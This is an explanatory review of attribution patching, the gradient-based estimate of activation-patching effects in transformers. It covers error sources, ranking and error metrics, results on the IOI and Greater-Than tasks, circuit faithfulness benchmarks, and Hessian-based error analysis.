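# Sources of error in gradient estimates of component ablations

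## What does a linear ablation score compute?

Ablation is a basic experiment in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its outputs. A researcher replaces the output of one part, runs the rest of the network again, and measures how much the final output changes. If it changes a lot, the part mattered on that input. Each part needs a separate run, and a large language model can have billions of parts to test, so researchers often estimate all the effects together from a single gradient. This method, called attribution patching, treats the network's response to each replacement as linear, and its estimates are wrong to the extent that the response is nonlinear.

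### The parts of a transformer

Most work on this estimate concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. This vector is called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from it and adds that update back, so the final vector is the starting vector plus all the layers' updates. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes the residual stream as the shared channel through which a model's components exchange information.

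Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at that position and every earlier one. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then averages the value vectors using these weights and multiplies the result by another matrix to produce its output.

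Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately. They consist of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and passes it through a nonlinear activation function. Layer normalization shifts and rescales the vector to a standard mean and spread before each layer uses it, and again before the final readout. The readout produces logits, one raw score per token in the vocabulary, and a final softmax turns these into probabilities for the next token.

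Here, a component is any part whose activation researchers can replace on its own, such as a neuron, an attention head, a single query, key or value vector, a whole layer's output, or a feature from a sparse autoencoder (a second network that represents each activation using a few features out of many). The same neuron operates at every token position, so many papers count it as a separate component at each position.

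### Activation patching

Activation patching is the exact experiment that the gradient approximates. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher runs the model on a matched prompt, "The Louvre is in", and saves the internal activations. The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt, replaces one component's activation with its value from the Louvre run, and recomputes all later layers. If the logit for "Rome" falls and the logit for "Paris" rises, that component carried information about the landmark. The researcher repeats this for each component. Both prompts are English sentences about a landmark's location, so a component that handles only these shared features has similar activations in both runs, and patching it changes little.

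The prompt that shows the behaviour is the clean prompt. The matched prompt that supplies the replacement values is the corrupted prompt, though Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, call it the noise prompt. A metric reduces the model's output to one number, such as the log-probability of the right answer or the difference between two logits. Write a for a component's activation on the clean prompt, a′ for its activation on the corrupted prompt, and δ = a′ − a for the activation gap between them. Let M be the metric as a function of this one activation, with the rest of the input fixed and everything downstream recomputed. Then the true effect of the component is

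M(a + δ) − M(a).

Older forms of ablation fit the same formula with a different replacement value. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, so δ = −a. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of prompts. Wang, Variengien and colleagues preferred the mean in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) because zero is arbitrary and later parts of the network may rely on the average activation as a constant offset. They also found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

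The Colosseum experiment uses what interpretability researchers call noising, which puts a corrupted activation into a clean run to find what breaks the behaviour. Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to find what restores it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two methods are not symmetric. Suppose a component C produces the right answer only when both A and B carry the clean signal. Noising A then breaks the behaviour, but denoising A restores nothing because B is still corrupted. If either signal is enough for C, noising A has no effect while B is intact, and denoising A fully restores the behaviour.

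In that last circuit, a noising estimate of zero for A would be perfectly accurate, even if zero seems an odd measure of A's importance. Numerical error is the difference between the estimate and the actual effect of the intervention, and here both are zero.

### From the true effect to the linear score

Calculus offers a way to guess M(a + δ) without running the patched model. Close to a, a smooth function nearly coincides with its tangent:

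M(a + δ) ≈ M(a) + ∇M(a)·δ.

The gradient ∇M(a) lists how fast the metric changes as each entry of the activation changes. The dot product multiplies each of these rates by the matching entry of δ and adds up the results. Subtracting M(a) from both sides leaves the true effect on the left and its estimate, the linear score, on the right:

M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a)·δ.

This is a first-order Taylor expansion, and the higher-order terms that it drops make up the error.

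*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) gives each component one coordinate, which is 0 for its activation on the clean prompt and 1 for its activation on the other prompt. The true effect of a component is the change in the metric when its coordinate moves from 0 to 1 while the rest stay at 0. The linear score approximates this change with the slope of the metric along that coordinate, taken where all coordinates are 0.

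Researchers usually want an average effect over many prompt pairs, and the averaging also introduces a small mismatch. Kramár and colleagues define a component's contribution as the absolute value of its average true effect, but they estimate it by averaging the absolute values of the linear scores, so that positive and negative estimates on different prompts don't cancel. If a component raises the metric on half the prompts and lowers it equally on the other half, its true contribution is zero but its estimated contribution is large, even if every linear score is exact.

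### Why one backward pass is enough

The saving comes from backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks. It starts at the metric and works backwards, computing the derivative of the metric with respect to each layer's activations from the derivatives for later layers. By the time it reaches the input, it has computed ∇M for every intermediate value in the network. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that the gradients attribution patching needs are intermediate terms of one ordinary backward pass.

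The full recipe is short:

1. Run the corrupted prompt forward and save every activation a′.
2. Run the clean prompt forward and save every activation a.
3. Run one backward pass from the metric on the clean prompt to get every gradient.
4. For each component, multiply its gradient by a′ − a.

All the gradients come from the same unpatched run, so the components can share it. Exact patching needs a separate run for each replacement, because each replacement changes the computation in later layers differently.

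For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla 70B, a large language model from DeepMind. The model has about 2.6 million neurons, each counted at every position. Exact patching would take one forward pass per node for each pair of prompts, or a month of computing per pair at a thousand passes per second. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has only 144 attention heads, in 12 layers of 12. Patching each head across all positions at once takes 144 short runs, so a researcher can compute the exact answer and check the estimate against it.

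For large models, Kramár and colleagues use the linear score as a filter. They sort the components by the size of their scores and run activation patching on them, starting with the largest, a step they call verification. Verification exposes components with inflated scores, but it misses important components whose scores are wrongly close to zero, because the budget runs out before patching reaches them.

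The formula predates its use on language models. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016, published at a conference in 2017), Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues used a first-degree Taylor polynomial to approximate how much the training loss would change if they removed a given part of a network. They then deleted the parts with estimates closest to zero to reduce the computation the network needed. Kramár and colleagues also credit a 2016 paper by Figurnov and co-authors on skipping redundant convolutions. Neel Nanda later proposed the version that takes its replacement value from another prompt, in a write-up titled *Attribution patching: Activation patching at industrial scale*, which Kramár and colleagues date to 2022. Interpretability researchers use the scores to find the highest-scoring parts rather than parts to delete.

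### A worked example

Suppose a component's activation is a single number, and the rest of the network computes the metric from it by a simple rule. The table shows two examples, one with a linear rule and one with a quadratic rule.

| Rule M(a) | Start a | End a + δ | True effect | Gradient at start | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + 5 | 3 | 1 | 7 − 11 = −4 | 2 | 2 × (−2) = −4 |
| a² | 3 | 1 | 1 − 9 = −8 | 6 | 6 × (−2) = −12 |
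| a² | 1 | 3 | 9 − 1 = 8 | 2 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| a² | 0 | 2 | 4 − 0 = 4 | 0 | 0 × 2 = 0 |

With the linear rule, the slope is 2 everywhere, so the score is exact for any δ. With the quadratic rule, the slope depends on the starting activation. The score is 1.5 times the effect when going from 3 to 1, but only half the effect when going from 1 to 3. The absolute error is δ² = 4 in all three quadratic rows, but in the last row it equals the whole effect because the starting point is the bottom of the curve, where the slope is zero.

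The case in the last row also arises in practice. Some researchers measure the effect of a patch by the KL divergence between the patched and original outputs, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The divergence is zero before any patch and can never be negative, so the unpatched run is at a minimum, where every gradient is zero and therefore every linear score is too. Syed and colleagues avoided the problem by using task-specific metrics, such as logit difference.

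The two middle rows show why the choice of linearization point matters. This is the activation at which the gradient is computed. Kramár and colleagues, like Syed and colleagues, compute the gradient on the clean prompt and estimate the effect of noising. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) instead introduces the method with clean values patched into a corrupted run and the gradient computed at the corrupted activation, then derives its results for a generic a and a + δ. Two papers can therefore use the same formula and report different scores for the same head, so anyone comparing their error figures has to check which prompt each paper used to compute the gradient.

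### Scores for components and scores for edges

Some researchers score edges to learn how components connect as well as which ones matter. The input to a head or an MLP layer is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, and an edge is the term that one earlier component contributes to the input of one later component. Patching a component changes the input of every later component that uses its output. Patching an edge directly changes the input of only one later component. The others still receive the clean value, but their inputs can change indirectly if they depend on the output of that component.

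Syed and colleagues apply the linear formula to edges and call the method edge attribution patching. An edge's score is the change in the earlier component's output multiplied by the gradient of the metric with respect to the later component's input. For example, one edge runs from the first head in layer 0 to the query input of the first head in layer 1. That input is a plain sum, so the metric has the same gradient with respect to every term. All edges into the same input therefore share one gradient, and a single backward pass again gives the gradients for every edge. The procedure then sorts the edges by absolute score and keeps the top k as a circuit, a small subgraph of the network that accounts for a behaviour.

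Edges far outnumber components, so running the exact experiment on every edge takes even more compute. Syed and colleagues found that repeated activation patching of edges took too much compute even on GPT-2 small, and included it only for a task on a smaller model. An edge score also measures only the effect along one connection, not a component's total effect. A head can have a modest effect along each of many edges and a large effect in total, or strong effects along two edges that move the metric in opposite directions.

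### Two recurring tasks

Much of the evidence on attribution patching comes from two short tasks for which earlier researchers had already identified a circuit in GPT-2 small. The first is indirect object identification (IOI). Wang and colleagues gave the model unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which should continue with "Mary". Their main metric was the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 examples, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. They traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads. To remove the information a head carries, they took replacement activations from sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats and no completion is clearly right.

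The second task, Greater-Than, comes from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). A typical prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and any two-digit number above 32 is a valid continuation. The metric is the total probability of the valid end years minus that of the invalid ones, and GPT-2 small averages 81.7%. The corrupted prompt replaces the last two digits of the start year with 01, which makes nearly every end year valid. The two tasks exercise different kinds of component. IOI depends mainly on attention heads, while Greater-Than relies heavily on the MLP layers near the end of the network, with a few heads supplying the start year.

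Later papers reuse these task names but not always the set-ups behind them. For IOI, Kramár and colleagues pair a sentence in which Michael gives Jessica a drink with one in which Ashley gives it to Michael, and they measure the negative log-probability of the clean answer. Zhang and Wang swap a name in IOI prompts, but for Greater-Than they put a random token at a fixed position in the prompt, and their metric is the log-probability of the correct next token. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that different corrupted prompts trace different properties of the model, so changing a name's value, position or grammatical role reveals different components. Changing the corrupted prompt also changes δ, and changing the metric changes M, so two error figures for "IOI" can describe quite different approximations.

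## How closely do linear scores match real ablations?

When a model is small enough for exact patching, researchers can compare the linear score of every component with its true effect. The linear scores usually rank most of the important components near the top, which is enough for a filter, but they are much less reliable as estimates of effect size. In one comparison across fourteen pairings of model and task, the average error on the five most important heads ranged from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. Evaluations of the same method can therefore differ widely, depending on whether they measure ranking or effect size.

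### Measures of agreement

A rank scatter plot is the simplest check. It plots each component's rank by true effect against its rank by linear score. If the rankings agree perfectly, every point lies on the diagonal, while a component with a large effect but a tiny score lies far to one side. Kramár and colleagues drew such a plot for attention components in Pythia-12B, an open model. Many of the points on that side of the diagonal were queries and keys, whose gradients can vanish when attention saturates.

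Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, condenses the plot into one number. It takes every pair of components and asks whether the two rankings put them in the same order:

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs.

Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated rankings give about 0. At τ = 0.5, three quarters of the pairs agree.

Top-k overlap measures only agreement about which components rank highest. It is the share of the k components with the largest true effects that are also among the k with the largest linear scores.

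Neither measure depends on the size of the scores, so Zhang and Wang use a third, top-5 relative error. This is the average absolute difference between the linear score and the true effect for the five components with the largest true effects, divided by the range of true effects (the largest minus the smallest).

Suppose five components have true effects of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, all others have none, and every linear score is exactly half the true effect. The ranking is perfect and the top-5 overlap is 100%. The errors are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, which average 3, so the top-5 relative error is 3/10, or 30%. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* instead divides the sum of the absolute errors by the sum of the absolute effects, which gives 15/30 here, or 50%.

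### Why missed components matter more than inflated ones

Kramár and colleagues built their measure around verification, where a researcher patches components in order of their linear scores. The cost of verified recall is the number of forward passes it takes to reach all K of the components with the largest true effects, including the passes needed to compute the scores:

cost(K) = cost of the scores + position in the list of the worst-placed of the K components.

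An oracle that already knew the true order would need exactly K passes.

When a researcher ablates components in order of score, a false positive (a component with a large score but a small effect) wastes one run, while a false negative (a small score but a large effect) can take thousands of runs to find. Suppose four of the five most important components are in positions 1 to 4 and the fifth is at position 2,000. A researcher with a budget of 100 runs finds the first four and sees no sign of the fifth, which takes 2,000 runs to reach. False positives also matter in large numbers, because a thousand of them push every component below them down a thousand places. Kramár and colleagues point out that this can create false negatives at a fixed budget.

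The false-negative rate depends on how large an effect must be to count as important and how far down the ranked list the researcher checks with real ablations. It is the share of important components that lie beyond that point. If the important components are the top k and the budget is also k runs, the rate is 100% minus the top-k overlap. A larger budget lowers it. Kramár and colleagues instead fix the share of important components to recover and report the compute needed to reach it. A 90% target, for example, allows a tenth of the important components to be missed.

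### The first systematic comparison

Kramár and colleagues published their comparison in March 2024. They used Pythia models in four sizes, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and measured true effects on the negative log-probability of the correct next token. They tested MLP neurons separately from attention components (queries, keys, values and head outputs).

Much of the work used single prompt pairs because collecting the exact effects takes so much compute. One pair asks for the country of a city, with Barcelona in the clean prompt and Beijing in the corrupted one, and another is an IOI pair. A third, harder pair consists of two unrelated passages from The Pile, a large collection of text, so the replacement activations have no particular connection to the clean prompt. Other tests averaged over two sets of prompts, one of 120 IOI pairs made from six names and one of 100 pairs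 in which the model has to choose between "a" and "an".

The obvious alternative to attribution patching is to patch components in random order. Kramár and colleagues also tried three ways of patching many components in one run:

- Subsampling patches random subsets. A component's estimated effect is the average result for subsets that contain it, minus the average for subsets that don't.
- The block method divides the components into fixed groups and patches each group as a whole. It then searches the groups with the largest effects one component at a time.
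- The hierarchical method nests small groups inside larger ones, so that it can discard a large group without opening it.

All three assume that patching a group changes the metric by about the sum of its members' separate effects. Attribution patching doesn't need this assumption because it estimates each component's effect separately.

Attribution patching clearly beat all of these alternatives at finding the most important components with little compute. It was only somewhat less effective on the unrelated passages, which is tentative evidence that it doesn't depend on carefully matched prompts. To summarise each compute curve in one number, the researchers averaged the compute on a logarithmic scale with weight 1/K, then divided by the oracle's result. The weighting keeps the many minor components from dominating the average.

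Kramár and colleagues then relaxed the recall target to 90% on the city and IOI pairs in the 12-billion-parameter model. Because this took less compute, they concluded that the missed components were a small minority. They drew this conclusion for AtP\*, their corrected version of the method, and don't state one for the plain version. They give no single false-negative rate for either. They also didn't test how close the estimated effects were to the true sizes, or count false positives, because verification measures the sizes and removes the false positives anyway. That is reasonable for someone who will verify the top-ranked components, but many circuit-finding methods use the scores directly.

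### Errors on the most important heads

In June 2026, Zhang and Wang reported the sizes of the errors in models from GPT-2 small to Gemma-2-9B. The table shows their results for uncorrected attribution patching on the nine model-task pairs for which they report head overlap. In both factual completion and Greater-Than, the corrupted prompt has a random token in a fixed position.

| Model and task | Heads | Kendall's τ | Top-5 overlap | Top-5 relative error |
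|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 144 | 0.57 | 87.6% | 18.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 208 | 0.65 | 86.8% | 16.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 384 | 0.35 | 81.6% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 1,024 | 0.41 | 77.6% | 19.8% |
| Pythia-410M, Greater-Than | 384 | 0.58 | 74.3% | 35.7% |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 144 | 0.69 | 69.5% | 44.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 208 | 0.72 | 47.3% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 1,024 | not given | 46.2% | 53.2% |
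| Pythia-410M, factual | 384 | not given | 31.3% | 68.7% |

The error depends more on the task than on the size of the model. Across all fourteen pairings, top-5 relative error was 15% to 22% on IOI and 42% to 69% on factual completion. The lowest figure, 7.4%, is for Greater-Than on Gemma-2-2B. It deserves some caution, because Zhang and Wang note that the task requires a two-digit number to be a single token and that Gemma's tokenizer splits such numbers. The next lowest is 14.8%, for IOI on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

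IOI is also the only one of the three tasks whose corrupted prompt is a natural sentence, so part of the gap between IOI and factual completion may come from the random tokens rather than from factual recall.

If a researcher can verify only five heads, an overlap of 31.3% means they miss more than two thirds of the five most important ones on an average prompt. With an overlap of 87.6%, they miss about one in eight.

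### How a good ranking can hide bad errors

Gemma-2-2B on factual completion has the highest rank correlation in the table but a top-5 overlap below 50%. Pythia-410M on IOI has the lowest correlation, with an overlap above 80%.

This is partly because Kendall's τ gives every pair of heads the same weight. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads and therefore 21,528 pairs, of which only 1,025, less than 5%, include one of the top five heads. So τ mostly measures the ordering of heads that nobody would put in a circuit. In Pythia-410M, many of the 384 heads probably have almost no effect on IOI, so their order is close to arbitrary. Disagreement about that order lowers τ without affecting the top of the list.

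Averaging also affects the results. Zhang and Wang computed τ after averaging the absolute scores over prompts, so a head that the scores misplace on half the prompts can still end up with a sensible average. The overlap figures appear to be averages of per-prompt results, since a single overlap between two lists of five heads can only be a multiple of 20%.

A linear score can badly underestimate an important head with little effect on τ. On IOI, over 50 prompts, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small had a true effect of 0.765 but a linear score of 0.174. It ranks 7th among the 144 heads by true effect and 27th by linear score. Moving one head down 20 places changes the order of only 20 of the 10,296 pairs, which lowers τ by about 0.004. But this head is the only one of the 20 most important heads missing from the top 20 by linear score, and a researcher verifying heads in order of linear score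 would have to check 27 to find it.

The errors can be heavily concentrated in a few components. In a small test on GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error. The average error over all components would then look small, even if those four were the ones a researcher cared about.

The same paper reports much smaller errors than Zhang and Wang do, but the two set-ups differ. On factual completion in Gemma-2-9B, the paper's uncorrected error for MLP neurons was 1.8% of the total effect. It was 1.5% on IOI and 1.4% on subject-verb agreement, where the model has to choose the right form of a verb. Zhang and Wang's top-5 error for factual completion in the same model was 60.8%, more than thirty times as large. However, they patched attention heads, corrupted the prompt with a random token, measured log-probability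 rather than logit difference, and divided by a different quantity. The two factual-completion figures therefore don't show how much of the gap comes from the method's accuracy on neurons and how much from the rest of the set-up.

### Recovering circuits that people had found

Another way to judge linear scores is by whether they lead to the right circuit. Syed and colleagues tested edge attribution patching this way in 2023, mainly comparing it with Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), a method by Conmy and colleagues. ACDC works through the network's graph of connections, tests edges by activation patching, and deletes those that hardly affect the output, with a new forward pass for each test.

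Syed and colleagues used IOI, Greater-Than and a third task, in which a small attention-only model completes the documentation of a Python function. For each task, they treated the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand as correct. They varied the number of edges each method kept and recorded, at every setting, the share of the circuit's edges that the method recovered and the share of other edges that it wrongly included. Plotting one share against the other gives a curve, and the area under it is 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 for guessing. Edge attribution patching had the largest area on two of the three tasks, and ACDC had the largest on the other.

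This is a little odd, since edge attribution patching only estimates the quantity that ACDC measures. Syed and colleagues found that the estimates weren't very accurate. On the Python task, the linear scores explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, so they inferred that the linear scores were about twice as large as they should be.

Scatter alone could account for nearly all of the doubling that the slope suggests. An R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52. If two sets of numbers have that correlation and equal spread, an ordinary least-squares line between them has a slope of about 0.52, even when neither set is larger overall.

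For the largest outliers, though, Syed and colleagues had direct evidence that the linear scores were too large. They moved an edge's activation gradually from its clean value to its corrupted value and recorded the metric along the way. The curve rose steeply at first and then flattened, so the estimate based on the initial slope exceeded the final change.

Poor estimates can still recover a circuit well because the test depends only on the order of the edges, and an edge with twice its proper score may well belong in the circuit anyway. Syed and colleagues also acknowledge that the circuits found by people, which serve as the right answers, are imperfect, so some edges counted as wrong may be real. They got better results on the Python task by using edge attribution patching as a fast first filter, then running ACDC to check the remaining edges with exact ablations.

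### Faithfulness and the MIB benchmark

A benchmark can avoid human-found circuits by testing whether a proposed circuit works. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, do this on IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice questions, with four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. They keep the circuit's activations, replace everything outside it with values from a corrupted prompt, and measure the logit difference m between the two competing answers. The circuit's faithfulness is

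f = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit)),

where the empty circuit is the model with every component replaced. If the full model has a logit difference of 3, the empty circuit −1 and the proposed circuit 2, then f = 3/4. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model's preference for the right answer.

Any method can reach f = 1 by keeping the whole network, so Mueller and colleagues measure f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. They summarise the curve of f against size in two ways. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and zero is best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) suggests CPR for finding the parts that help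 a model perform a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task, including the effects of parts that work against the right answer.

Exact patching of edges does not always beat the linear scores on faithfulness, so faithfulness is not a test of numerical accuracy. The table compares the two, along with randomly chosen circuits. Mueller and colleagues trained the InterpBench model to contain a known IOI circuit, so its score is the area under the recovery curve, as in Syed and colleagues' experiments.

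| Test | Random | Exact edge patching | Linear edge scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI (CMD, lower is better) | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI (CMD, lower is better) | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice (CMD, lower is better) | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| InterpBench, IOI (area, higher is better) | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.73 |

Exact patching does slightly better than the gradient estimate on GPT-2 and much worse everywhere else. On InterpBench it does worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this could be because they ran exact patching on fewer examples, as it is so slow. They also point to a limitation of both methods, which score each edge with all the other edges intact, whereas the faithfulness test removes many edges together. This limitation can't fully explain the results, since a method that learns which edges to keep while ablating many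 at once didn't score highest either.

A small example shows how exact scores can produce an unfaithful circuit. Let x and y be the activations of two components, both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and let the metric be

M = x + y − xy.

On the clean prompt, M = 1. Patching x or y alone changes nothing, as in the earlier circuit where either signal was enough, so both true effects are zero. Both gradients are also zero, so the linear scores are exactly right. But a method that keeps the highest-scoring components would drop both x and y, and M would fall to 0.

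The −xy term causes the problem. To second order, the effect of patching several components together is the sum of their separate effects plus a cross term δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ for each pair i and j, where Hᵢⱼ contains the mixed second derivatives of the metric with respect to the two activations. In the example, the cross term is (−1) × (−1) × (−1) = −1, which is the entire joint effect. Even an exact score for a single component doesn't include this term. Large errors also don't necessarily reduce faithfulness, since doubling every linear score would leave every circuit unchanged.

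The rules for choosing and measuring a circuit affect the result too. Zhang and Wang ran the official MIB evaluation on edge attribution patching for IOI in Qwen2.5-0.5B and got a CPR of 0.27, which is poor, and a CMD of 0.04, which is very good. The two numbers come from different circuits, because the evaluation keeps the edges with the most positive scores for CPR and those with the largest absolute scores for CMD. A single set of circuits couldn't produce both, since an average f of 0.27 would put the average distance from 1 at 0.73 or more. Their CMD also differs from the 0.15 that Mueller and colleagues report for the same model, task and method, so small differences between papers on this benchmark don't mean much.

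MIB counts a whole component as all of its outgoing edges, which makes circuits built from component scores look large. On GPT-2 small, component scores got a CMD of 0.38 on IOI, compared with 0.03 for edge scores. Mueller and colleagues attribute these circuits' poor results mainly to this counting rule, so the gap is weak evidence about how accurate the component scores are.

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) also object, in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, that more accurate scores can get a worse CMD. A method that correctly identifies components working against the right answer gives them large absolute scores and so includes them in the circuit, which lowers f and raises CMD.

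## What is the size of the error, and where in the network does it arise?

The error of a linear score depends on how much the metric's slope changes on the way from the clean activation to the corrupted one. A Taylor expansion splits this error into a quadratic term that researchers can compute and a remainder that they can only bound.

### The error formula

Imagine patching a component gradually. Let g(t) = M(a + tδ) be the metric when the activation has moved a fraction t of the way from a to a′. The true effect is g(1) − g(0). The linear score is g′(0), the slope at the start. The error E, meaning the true effect minus the linear score, adds up the differences between the later slopes and the first one:

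E = ∫₀¹ [g′(t) − g′(0)] dt = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) g″(t) dt.

The second derivative g″ is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. Curvature near the start has the most weight because it changes the slope for the rest of the path.

For an activation with many entries, g″(t) = δᵀH(a + tδ)δ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric. The element in row i and column j is the rate at which the metric's slope along activation entry i changes as entry j changes. Multiplying by δ on both sides leaves only the curvature along the direction of the patch.

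If H were constant along the path, the integral would be ½δᵀHδ. Since it usually isn't, Zhang and Wang write

E = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ),

where H is the Hessian at the linearization point and Φ is the remainder. To bound Φ, they assume that M is twice differentiable along the path and that its curvature changes at a limited rate. Specifically, H(a + tδ) differs from H(a) by at most L₃t‖δ‖, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the activation gap and L₃ is some finite constant. The size of a difference between two matrices here means the most that it can stretch a vector of length 1. Then

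|Φ(δ)| ≤ L₃‖δ‖³ ∫₀¹ t(1 − t) dt = L₃‖δ‖³/6.

The second derivative of the earlier rule M(a) = a² is 2 everywhere, so L₃ = 0 and the error was exactly δ² in every row.

The quadratic term isn't always dominant, though Zhang and Wang call it that. For head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, the important IOI head that attribution patching ranked 27th, the average linear score fell short of the true effect by 0.591, and the quadratic term closed only 0.230 of that gap. On IOI in Pythia-410M, adding the quadratic term to the scores raised the top-5 relative error from 22.3% to 47.5%, so the remainder there was substantial.

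### When the bound is no help

The bound doesn't apply to a function with a corner or a jump on the path. If M(a) = max(0, a) and a moves from −1 to 2, the metric rises by 2, but the linear score and the quadratic term are both zero because the gradient and the second derivative are zero at −1. All of the error comes from the corner at zero, where the second derivative doesn't exist. The hard thresholds in many sparse autoencoders cause the same problem.

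It can also fail for smooth functions if δ is large. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), rises from 0 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends. Moving a from 10 to −10 lowers it by almost 1, but the linear score and the quadratic term together predict a fall of only 0.01, because both use derivatives from the flat region around 10. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) similarly warns that saturation can hide the signal when the Hessian is used to measure interactions between features, just as it does for the gradient. The cubic bound still holds here, but even the smallest valid L₃ gives a limit of about 15, which is useless for a function that can never change by more than 1.

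Researchers also don't know L₃ in advance. Zhang and Wang estimated it for attention heads by measuring the curvature at the start, middle and end of each path, on 20 prompts per model. The resulting bound held for 82% of the head-prompt pairs in GPT-2, where it was typically 3.4 times as large as the actual remainder, and for 95% in Gemma-2-2B, where it was typically 7.6 times as large.

With a valid L₃, the bound could never fail. It failed because three points in one direction can only give a lower limit on L₃. In GPT-2, most of the failures were in layer 0, where the estimates were largest. The check suggests that the cubic bound is a reasonable guide for most heads in these two models, but it doesn't guarantee that the bound holds for any particular head, and it didn't include neurons, queries or keys.

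### Curvature from a later layer

The Hessian in the formula describes the whole network after the patch, so a component can have a large error even if the next operation is perfectly linear. Suppose a component's activation has two entries, x and y. The next layer adds them to get u = x + y, and a later layer squares the result:

M = u² = (x + y)².

If (x, y) starts at (1, 0) and the patch adds δ = (1, 1), the sum u goes from 1 to 3, so M goes from 1 to 9 and the true effect is 8. The starting slope along each entry is 2u = 2, so the linear score is 2 + 2 = 4, which is 4 too low. All four entries of H are 2, so the second-order term ½δᵀHδ is ½ × 8 = 4, which equals the error. The addition has no curvature, so the entire error comes from the square in the later layer.

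With δ = (1, −1) instead, u stays at 1, and both the true effect and the linear score are zero. The Hessian is the same as before, but the metric is flat in the direction of the patch.

### Is the main source local or downstream?

Zhang and Wang argue that real networks behave like this example, and that most of the error comes from the downstream network rather than from the nonlinearity next to the component. Their main evidence concerns MLP neurons patched before the activation function f, where z is the weighted sum of a neuron's inputs. They compared the curvature of the metric with respect to z with the local curvature f″(z). The metric's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large across three model families, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting the score with ½f″(z)δ² gave an error of more than 750%, much worse than leaving the score uncorrected.

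This comparison leaves out a factor. Write G for the metric as a function of the neuron's output f(z). By the chain rule,

M″(z) = G′ · f″(z) + G″ · f′(z)²,

with G′ and G″ taken at that output. The first term is the local contribution and the second comes from the downstream network. But the local contribution is G′ · f″(z), not f″(z) alone, because the metric may depend strongly or weakly on this neuron.

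Suppose the rest of the network only multiplies the neuron's output by 0.01, so all the curvature comes from the neuron's activation function f. Let f be GeLU, a smooth activation function common in language models, and let z go from 0 to 1. The true effect is 0.0084 and the linear score is 0.0050. Adding ½f″(0), about 0.40, to the linear score gives 0.404, an error of about 4,700%. Multiplying the added term by 0.01 first gives 0.0090, an error of 7%. A large error from using f″(z) without the downstream factor is therefore not evidence that the curvature is downstream. The low correlation isn't evidence of this either, because the omitted factor, G′, varies in size and sign from neuron to neuron.

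The figures are also hard to reconcile. If f″(z) were at most half the network curvature, using it as a correction would change the estimate by at most half the quadratic term. A change that small couldn't raise a typical error from about 35% to above 750%, though the two results may come from different neurons or different kinds of average.

Zhang and Wang's other measurements are a more direct test. The table shows their median relative errors over all the components they measured, not just the most important ones.

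| Patched activation | Next nonlinear operation | Median error of linear score |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron, before its activation function | The activation function | 33–35% |
| Neuron, after its activation function | A later normalization | 4–6% |
| Attention head output | A later normalization | 4–7% |
| Residual stream after a layer | A later normalization | 42–45% |

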